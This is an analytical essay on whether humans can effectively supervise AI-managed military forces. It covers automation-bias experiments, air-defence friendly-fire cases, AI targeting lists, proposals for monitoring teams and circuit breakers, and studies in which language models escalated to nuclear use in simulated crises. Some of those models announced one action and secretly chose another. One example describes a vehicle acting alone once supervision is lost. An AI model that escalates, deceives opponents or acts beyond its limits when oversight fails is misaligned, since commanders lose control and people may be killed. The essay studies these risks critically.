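*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to such advice in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as wing shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could then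 change their answer.

Willingness to switch after AI advice varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

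The curve measures reliance on AI more directly than it measures bias, because it counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who does little better than chance has good reason to take advice from a well-tested source. The fall at the top of the scale depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

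Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and age, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

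This is encouraging for supporters of human supervision, but the identification of an aircraft from its outline is much easier to check than a plan for 26 elements. The cadets were also volunteers in a classroom exercise, with no exhaustion or danger. Their AI training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. It also could not measure errors of omission.

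Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the AI. More usefully, the study found that the cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and treated human and AI advisers almost alike. A good supervisor should behave roughly this way, provided the claims about testing are true.

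Players in the Mosaic Warfare games accepted most of the software's plans with little question and chose between them by a single score. Clark and colleagues had set out to test whether commanders could come to trust such software, and took this acceptance as evidence that commanders could. But players could have accepted a plan without examining it, so the games did not show whether the trust was justified.

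Players were more likely to object when a plan included an unusual combination of units. Clark and colleagues suggest that the software should explain how much each unit contributes, partly to make commanders less inclined to break up the groups it proposes. Such an explanation could help an officer find a mistake, but it could also discourage a necessary change, particularly if its designers judge it by how often people accept the plan.

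### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate. Even an operator who tries to supervise carefully therefore has to take over in the hardest situations, after losing much of the practice that the easier ones used to provide.

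Operators also lose track of the situation. An air-defence officer who has assigned interceptors by hand for an hour knows which ships are running low and which tracks have been unreliable. If the officer has instead watched software do it, they may have to work this out after the software fails, when a missile is 90 seconds away.

Watching for rare failures is difficult. If an officer reviews 20 plans a day and one in 1,000 has a serious fault, the officer will see a faulty plan about once every 50 days. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot maintain effective attention for long when almost nothing happens. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, might require the most investment in operator training.

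Armed forces can reduce the loss of skill by making staffs plan without software at regular intervals. They could also insert faulty plans into exercises, much as airport security machines insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. Both methods take up staff time that the software was supposed to save, and neither recreates the pressure of a real attack.

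### Two mistakes in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew told the captain, who had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire, that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code.

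The display contributed to the confusion because it gave the altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Later analysts suggested that a change of track number was another cause. The network had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft.

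Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected a correct identification of the aircraft as an airliner. The investigation's findings better support the explanation that the crew misread the data. Aegis showed them accurate measurements but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner.

The Vincennes incident shows that human approval and accurate data are not enough if people under stress misread the data. It does not justify automatic firing, because someone would still have had to decide what the software should treat as hostile. A rule against firing at aircraft that send civilian codes might have saved the airliner, but an enemy could have exploited it by sending a civilian code from a bomber.

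During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The British inquiry found that the Patriot software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, and the inquiry thought the Tornado's identification system had probably failed.

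The F/A-18 was lost under a different form of supervision. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer responding to a false missile track ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was set to fire automatically, which the officer had not realised, that order was enough to launch the missiles.

Horowitz and Kahn describe both losses as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings. False alarms were also likely because coalition flights far outnumbered incoming missiles. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on just one sortie in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and more than 80% of its missile alarms would have been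 false.

A crew that knew this would have had reason to check a second source before firing. But the battery that fired on the Tornado was poorly connected to the rest of the force, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The case is strong evidence against relying on an approval that merely repeats the software's classification, but weaker evidence against automated missile defence itself, since crews working by hand might have failed to stop the nine real missiles.

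### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Air-defence crews have seconds or minutes to decide, whereas staff listing people or buildings to attack can often take longer. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said that an earlier check of a sample had found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

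The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They draw on later Washington Post reporting and attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. However, they mention the dispute only in passing.

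If the reported figures were right, a list of 37,000 names would have contained about 3,700 errors, and checking that each target was male would have removed only the women. At half an hour per name, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have reviewed the whole list in less than three weeks. Short checks would therefore reflect what commanders chose to require more than any limit on human attention.

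The explanation Kahn and colleagues favour also makes commanders responsible, but for an earlier decision. A commander who lowers the confidence needed to put someone on a list can add thousands of names with one decision. An analyst who then checks each name carefully, but only against that lower standard, will approve people whom a stricter commander would have left off.

The best-supported facts about 2026 concern speed and volume. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran. The system gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and helped the US attack thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues also report that, before 2026, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that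 had more than 2,000.

These figures support the weaker claim that commanders benefit from AI help, but provide little information about supervision. Officers who receive information sooner can use the extra time to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets. To tell which they did, one would need to know how long they spent on each target, how many recommendations they rejected, and how many strikes hit something other than what they expected. A low rejection rate could mean that the software was accurate or that nobody was checking.

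### Proposals for keeping supervision effective

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to change what people supervise. The more familiar idea, meaningful human control, requires a person to understand what a system is doing and have enough time to intervene. They argue that this sacrifices much of the benefit of autonomy and breaks down when the communications link is lost. They would extend mission command to machines, so that a commander gives a machine an aim, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets it work out how to proceed.

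In one fictional example, an unmanned vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden one. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour after hearing about it.

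Hepworth and colleagues present this as the machine equivalent of good initiative. The main objection is that the limit stopped applying as soon as nobody could supervise the vehicle. That was sensible for an ambulance, but an armed vehicle that followed the same rule could extend an attack beyond its boundary because jamming had prevented it from requesting permission.

The commander could avoid this by saying which limits the machine may relax. An earlier proposal by S. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" to this debate, comes closer to that. It is modeled on the instructions patients write about their future medical care, and would specify in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. But neither patients nor commanders can foresee every situation.

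Applying mission command to machines also removes one of its safeguards, which is that a human subordinate may question an order that seems strange. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a basic principle of the doctrine, does not apply to a machine, and would replace it with confidence based on training and testing. But a subordinate may question an order for reasons that nobody thought to test.

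*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes a separate team to watch the software. The paper compares the team's members to mahouts, who controlled war elephants while soldiers fought from the animals' backs. The team would run several AI models with different designs or training data, look for unusual behaviour, and switch models or turn them off. Other software would learn from the team and take over the monitoring if communications failed. A simpler program with fixed rules could withdraw the weapons if they behaved strangely or went too long without human supervision.

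This would address one cause of the Patriot losses, because the people deciding whether to fire would not also have to judge whether the software was working. Using several models would also make it harder for an enemy to defeat every weapon with one trick. But the operators might have too much to do. If three models each independently make errors in 5% of decisions, at least one will be wrong in about 14% of them. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the team would face about 143 such cases, or one every 25 seconds. If the models had learned from the same faulty data, they might instead all give the same wrong answer, leaving the operators with no warning.

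The monitoring software would also need supervision, because it would learn from operators while the link was working and then act alone in conditions it might never have seen them handle. Feldman and colleagues describe a concept and do not report a trial, so the rule that withdraws the weapons is probably the most dependable part of their design. An enemy who discovered the rule could try to trigger it.

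A commander could also limit the number of decisions, or require a minimum time for each. The burden this adds depends heavily on the task. If a headquarters had to examine each planned target for at least five minutes, the 5,000 targets a day that officials at the XVIII Airborne Corps hope for would require about 42 people working ten-hour shifts. This is about twice the 20 people who used Maven, but a small fraction of the 2,000 in the older cell. For planned attacks, the number of targets is weak evidence for the stronger claim that people cannot supervise the force.

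The main objection to such limits is that they could fail in an emergency. A destroyer with 90 seconds' warning could not follow a five-minute rule, and an enemy who knew that a crew could approve only 20 shots in an attack could send 21 missiles. Commanders could exempt defence against incoming missiles and use limits set in advance for it instead, but they would have to define the exemption narrowly. Otherwise a staff in a hurry could describe an attack on a missile launcher as defence and skip the five minutes.

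## Whether war requires such speed, and what happens when both sides have it

A rule that delays decisions by five minutes does almost no harm when a headquarters is planning tomorrow's airstrike, but it could lead to the loss of a destroyer that has 90 seconds' warning of an attack. How far armed forces need to automate depends partly on how many of their decisions must be made as quickly as the destroyer's. A delay that is harmless against a slow enemy may be fatal against a fast one, so the need for automation also depends on the opponent's speed.

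### Why each side has a reason to automate

Suppose an enemy missile launcher fires, stays where it is for ten minutes and then drives away. A staff that takes 16 minutes to choose a weapon will hit empty ground, however good its choice. Software that plans in seconds could allow the staff to destroy the launcher, provided the weapon reaches it within the ten minutes. If the weapon takes 12 minutes to arrive, the launcher will escape even with the faster planning.

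Where speed does help, both sides have a reason to automate even if neither wants to. Each country would most like to be the only one with automated forces and least like to be the only one without them. Both may prefer that neither automates, since automation on both sides gives neither an advantage and makes accidents more likely. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off automating whatever the other does, so both automate and end up with the outcome they like less.

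Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace already move too fast for unaided human thought, and that acting at machine speed brings more advantage than waiting for slower international norms. She would still keep people in direct control of decisions that risk escalation. She gives no timings, though, so her essay does not help identify which decisions need machine speed.

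The dilemma exists only where automation gives a real advantage. A country can leave people in charge of slower operations without losing much, even if its enemy automates them.

### Where seconds count and where they do not

Missile defence is the clearest case for speed. The destroyer's radar detects a missile 28 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. If the officer takes a minute to decide and the interceptor averages 900 metres a second, the two meet about 7.5 kilometres from the ship. If the interceptor misses, 25 seconds remain, which is too short for another one-minute decision. If software fires after one second, the interceptor meets the missile nearly 21 kilometres out, leaving more than a minute to try again. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 91%.

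Electronic warfare can be faster still. Some radars change frequency from one pulse to the next, hundreds or thousands of times a second, which is too fast for anyone to retune a jammer by hand. Drone swarms are difficult because of their numbers as well as their speed. If 50 drones approach a ship at 40 metres a second and the crew detects them two kilometres away, it has 50 seconds to respond, or one second for each drone.

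Limits on what such software may fire at or jam are easier to set in advance for a ship in an empty stretch of sea than for one near an airport.

Most of a campaign is much slower. Suppose the admiral wants a ship 120 nautical miles away to destroy a coastal radar, and software cuts the planning from 20 minutes to 10 seconds.

| Step | With human planning | With software planning |
|---|---|---|
| A drone locates the radar | 2 hours | 2 hours |
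| The staff or software draws up a plan | 20 minutes | 10 seconds |
| The admiral reviews it | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The crew loads fuel and weapons | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| The ship sails at 20 knots | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| The ship attacks and checks the result | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total | 11 hours | About 10 hours 40 minutes |

Planning becomes 120 times faster, but the operation becomes only 3% faster. In general, if planning takes up a share f of the total time and software makes it s times faster, then

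new total = old total × (1 − f + f / s)

Even instant planning cannot save more than the share of the total time spent planning, which is 3% here. For the destroyer defending itself, that share was 88%, because deciding took up 60 of the 68 seconds between detection and interception.

Fast planning is more useful to the admiral as a way to plan later, with newer information. If a human staff finishes its plan before the ship loads its weapons, the information behind the plan will be nearly eight hours old by the time of the attack. With software, the staff can revise the plan when the ship is almost in range, though it can no longer change which weapons are aboard.

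Communications can also limit how fast forces act. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran a wargame about using long-range underwater drones in a war over Taiwan. These drones can stay at sea for a long time and are hard to find, but they are slow, and commanders cannot constantly send them new tasks because the drones have limited communications. A planner that produced new orders every second would therefore be of little use for directing them.

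Sometimes a government benefits from deciding slowly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers met for many hours, and several who had first favoured an airstrike came to support a blockade. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow the pace so that people can calm down and consider the other side's position.

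### Whether Boyd was really arguing for speed

Advocates of faster decisions often cite Colonel Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop. The political scientist James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks they have misread him. The popular version has four steps in a circle, which suggests that whoever completes it fastest will win. In his last presentation, in 1995, Boyd drew a more complicated version in which orientation affects all the other steps. People orient themselves using their culture, past experience and new information, and their orientation influences what they notice and which options they consider.

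The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data on the airliner's altitude, but they were in a battle and expected an attack. Getting the same data sooner would not have corrected that expectation.

Johnson also quotes Boyd's view that the faster rhythm of the lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, or the organisation will lose coherence. A destroyer's crew may make a new decision every few seconds while the admiral revises the aims every few hours. If the ships' software can start new attacks faster than the admiral can reconsider the aims, the fleet may carry out many attacks that no longer serve a purpose.

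Johnson argues that restricting AI to small tactical decisions would not solve this, because sinking one ship can change the course of a war. He also argues that machine learning extrapolates from past data, and there is very little data for something like a nuclear crisis. People, he says, can look for the best explanation of an event they have never seen before.

The best reply is that delay also harms good judgement, because the situation changes while people think. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose that machines do the observing, much of the orienting and the acting, so that the commander's picture of events stays current. People would set the aims and limits and decide whether to use force. The paper is about contests over information and opinion, but the argument also applies to a fleet.

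This proposal has two drawbacks. It gives machines part of the orienting, the step Johnson most wants people to do. And if a person still makes every decision to use force, that person will be too slow for the 50 drones unless one decision can cover many shots.

Johnson's criticism is strongest for strategy. Recognising that a missile is heading for the transport is also orientation, and software can do it well. Today's language models can also suggest explanations for unfamiliar events, which weakens his claim that machines only extrapolate. An admiral would still need a reason to believe the explanation, though. Boyd's two rhythms support having machines handle fast control and people handle slower command, as long as the machines cannot commit the force to an action that people would have wanted to consider first.

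### When two automated forces meet

Each side can test its software against its own simulations but not against the enemy's real software. In financial markets, programs that each worked as designed have caused trouble together.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Federal regulators traced this "flash crash" partly to a firm that used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program matched its pace to the volume of trading and ignored the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. A British trader later admitted placing fake orders to mislead other traders, though experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

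An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Regulators later added such "circuit breakers" for individual shares and reduced the price fall needed to halt the whole market.

Military software could get into a similar loop. Suppose navy A's software responds to an alert by readying 0.9 launchers for every one that navy B has readied, and B's software readies 1.3 for every one of A's. In each round, A's number changes by a factor of

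0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

After ten rounds A has nearly five times as many launchers ready as it started with, even though its programmers told the software always to respond with less than it faced. The numbers would have shrunk only if the programmers had chosen a factor below 1 / 1.3, or about 0.77, and they could not have known that without knowing B's rule. The ten rounds take ten minutes if each takes a minute, but if human staffs take a day over each round, the two governments have ten days to notice and talk.

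The comparison with markets understates some of the dangers of war. Nobody can halt two navies at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders, or undo the sinking of a ship the way exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's trades. A five-second pause is also riskier in war, because a crew that turns off its missile defences may die, while a trader who stops trading may only lose money.

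Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in seconds, but in war, launchers run out of missiles and ships take hours to arrive. Those delays give people time to intervene, at least until missiles are in the air.

A navy could also install a circuit breaker of its own. For example, its software could stop new attacks after ten launches until an officer authorized more, while continuing to shoot down incoming missiles. An enemy who knew the rule could exploit the pause, but the ships could still defend themselves. A pause that bound both sides would require an agreement between them.

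### What wargames have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give these systems and changed the settings to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

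*Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment, a set of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in early 2023. The players all had at least ten years' experience in national security, and CSIS randomly varied how much information they received about a rival power's adoption of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies they chose, and CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities would probably not change the perceived risk of escalation. But the games tested how people respond to a rival's AI, not how two automated forces would interact.

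More cautious advice is not always safer. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI and a group of people each played the US National Security Council. The people acted more aggressively early on, escorting ships through a Chinese blockade and calling an attack on a US satellite an act of war. China backed down against the people but invaded Taiwan against the more measured AI. The difference could have been chance, since there was only one such comparison, but the result is a reason not to treat a low escalation score as success.

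### Language models in simulated crises

Research on language models in this role grew quickly in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, each of which played all eight countries in a 14-day simulation and chose from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

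Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of the Rivera game with one small model and showed that the results change easily. Lowering a setting that controls the randomness of the model's answers cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to think about de-escalation, cut it by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But their game did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Also, if such a short instruction can halve escalation, a careless or hostile change to the instructions might increase it.

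In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each of the 329 turns, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or sent other nuclear signals. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64–86% of its games.

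No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, such as a threat or an attack, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, usually by showing restraint, but won 75% of the games with a deadline, in which it escalated far more. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. He also programmed random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, without telling its opponent. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less extreme choice.

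*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8–22% of answers.

Some of the gap between the two studies comes from repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance in every turn would add up to a 28% chance over a game. The rest probably comes from the studies' designs. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and he told some of them that they were playing an unpredictable leader.

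The answers in the benchmark were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

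A commander should therefore not rely on a single answer from such a model. But these studies cannot show how likely a real war is to escalate. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their multiple-choice questions left out options such as consulting allies. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* says that Payne's simulations offer limited insight into real escalation. An article in War on the Rocks points out that wargames traditionally produce evidence about people, including players' professional habits and beliefs, and a language model playing a general does not provide this evidence.

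The simulations also provide little evidence about machine speed. They proceed in turns, so neither side gains anything by answering first, and Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time to think. The models played or advised national leaders, whereas planning software for a linked force would mostly choose which ship fires at which missile. RAND's game is more relevant, but it is only one game.

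### Whether the enemy can recognise restraint

Clark and colleagues argue that an enemy will hesitate to attack a Mosaic force if it cannot predict what the force will do. Reichborn-Kjennerud (2022), in *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring*, a report for Norway's Defence Commission, replies that the same uncertainty could make the enemy attack first. A government that expects almost no warning may decide that waiting is too risky.

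He also objects that the concept's supporters hardly discuss what happens when the enemy has nuclear weapons. If US forces destroy such an enemy's command systems and vital infrastructure, he argues, the enemy has to escalate quickly or be destroyed. His argument leaves out the possibility of a ceasefire, but a government that has lost contact with its forces would find one harder to carry out.

A force that keeps changing shape also makes it harder to signal restraint. Suppose the enemy thinks the chance of an attack is 50%, then sees a group of unmanned vessels turn back. A force that had called off an attack would turn back 90% of the time. If a force preparing to attack would also turn back 60% of the time, because its software keeps rearranging it, the enemy should still put the chance of an attack at 40%. If the group were an aircraft carrier and its escorts, which would turn back only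 10% of the time before an attack, the enemy's estimate should fall to 10%.

People misread each other's signals even without automation. In a 2014 simulation by the Long Term Strategy Group, the Chinese side moved its ballistic missile submarines to show resolve, but the American players missed the signal because they never received intelligence about the move. Automation adds new difficulties. RAND's players signalled resolve through their autonomy settings, which a real enemy could not see. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to calm a crisis.

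Armed forces could keep some large, crewed ships partly for signalling, since RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones. To show restraint with its smaller vessels, a government could send them back to port and unload their missiles in view of the enemy's satellites. Getting the vessels ready again would take hours or days, and that delay would make the signal believable.

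## What doctrine, law and testing require of an AI-managed force

A government can signal restraint by unloading its missiles only if its forces do what it orders. Doctrine sets out who gives orders and how, law limits what those orders may be, and testing checks that equipment will carry them out. Most of these rules assume that units stay in the same groups, and equipment in the same configuration, for months or years, which is no longer true when software regroups a force every hour.

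### What mission command presupposes

Mission command grew out of reforms that the Prussian army made after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. An order in this tradition states both the task and its purpose. The US Army's doctrine lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk.

An older, naval example is the Battle of the Nile in 1798. The French fleet lay at anchor near the shore and expected an attack only from the sea. Captain Thomas Foley, who led the British line, saw room to pass on the landward side and took his ship through. Others followed and found that the French had not prepared their guns on that side. Historians still argue over whether Admiral Nelson had suggested the move, but Nelson had spent weeks explaining his ideas to his captains, so Foley had good reason to think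 he would approve.

Software can easily give every unit the same map and orders, but it is harder to give them a shared understanding of what the orders are for. Suppose the admiral orders an unmanned vessel to destroy a coastal radar by noon so that the transport can pass unseen, and at eleven the transport turns back. A captain who heard this would ask whether the attack was still needed, but software given only the target and the deadline would attack. A language model given the whole order might work out that the attack is now pointless, provided someone tells it about the transport. Testers can measure how often a model does this by writing scenarios in which the task no longer serves its purpose.

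Such tests can replace some of the trust a commander would place in a human subordinate, as Hepworth and colleagues propose. But mission command also requires subordinates to trust their superiors. They take the initiative because they expect their superiors to forgive honest mistakes. Software doesn't need this reassurance, but the people who approve its plans do. If a lieutenant expects punishment for wrongly overruling the software, but not for wrongly following it, she will follow it. Better displays and training will not help much unless her superiors also treat the two mistakes alike.

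### Who commands after the software regroups the units

US doctrine calls for unity of command, meaning each unit answers to one commander at a time. When a unit is transferred, an order specifies who takes over, when, and with how much authority. For example, the new commander may be allowed to direct a ship's movements but not to change its main mission.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". Under that definition, software can propose moving a vessel from the admiral's group to the lieutenant's and send the order, but the authority has to come from a person. The admiral could approve each move while in contact, but moves made after jamming has cut the admiral off would need a rule approved in advance, for example that any vessel out of contact for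 ten minutes joins the nearest group with an officer in it.

Even when authority is clear, frequent regrouping takes up commanders' time. Suppose the lieutenant has eight elements and the software replaces each one every half hour, so she receives 16 new elements an hour. If she needs two minutes to learn what each one carries, how much fuel it has and what it may fire at, she spends 32 minutes of every hour doing so. Regrouping every three hours would reduce this to about five minutes. Limiting how often the software may regroup the force would therefore make the force easier to command, though it would sometimes leave a unit in the wrong place.

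The targets a unit may fire at can also depend on which country owns it. Many of the NATO countries that sent troops to Afghanistan restricted what those troops could do, and an allied frigate might have permission only to defend itself. The software has to keep applying these restrictions when the frigate changes groups. Otherwise the lieutenant could order an attack that the frigate's government has forbidden.

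US Army orders also explain the intent of the commander two levels up, so that subordinates can act sensibly if they lose contact with their immediate superior. After a regrouping, that commander may be someone the lieutenant has never met. Software can send her the new commander's intent in a few lines, but she would lack the weeks of conversation that Foley could draw on.

Staff officers would spend less time writing orders and more time checking what goes into the software, such as the value assigned to each target, the age of reports and the restrictions on each unit. Junior leaders would need to practice making decisions that someone more senior usually makes, such as whether destroying a radar is worth losing three vessels.

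The Pentagon has begun to create specialist robotics careers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team planning the new command was due to direct the services on these careers by 4 December 2026. The acting Army secretary has ordered autonomous units for aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineer formations, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Specialists can operate and maintain the machines, but if software can put a robotic unit under almost any officer, the other officers will need training too.

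### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. FAS's *weapons autonomy* gives the original definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

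CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, points out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The reissue did not change this, and DoD ManTech quotes an official who called it "a clarification, not a major change". How much human control is appropriate depends on the weapon and the setting. It may be enough for a person to decide when to turn on a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, but a drone that looks for vehicles near a town would need much closer control.

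Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles. The directive's other safeguards, as Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised them in a letter to the defence secretary, require weapons to work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow people to stop them, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate them.

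Planning software is harder to fit into this policy because it is not itself a weapon. Suppose the software finds a target, chooses a vessel to attack it and shows the plan to an officer, who approves it after ten seconds. Formally, the officer has selected the target, so the missile does not count as autonomous. If the same software instead fires unless the officer objects within ten seconds, it can select and engage a target without further human action, so the software and the missile together appear to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive treats the two arrangements very differently, but they would be almost identical in practice if the officer approved every plan.

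Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, and they discuss decision-support software separately from autonomous weapons. This is a good reason to write separate rules for planning software instead of expanding the definition of a weapon to include it. In his letter, Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for keeping the current definitions but updating them.

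The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and required it to review the policy every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Gallego worried that the short deadline would weaken the reviews, because the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The memorandum applies to planning software because it covers all AI that the military adopts. It requires such AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when needed. This doesn't require anyone to approve each action. But if the stronger claim is true, and people cannot effectively supervise an AI-managed force, that force would violate the president's policy. The policy cannot make supervision possible, and a government that was losing a war could change the policy.

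### The drive for faster adoption

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the strategy's promise of an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Its seven leading projects included the Agent Network battle-management software. The strategy set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

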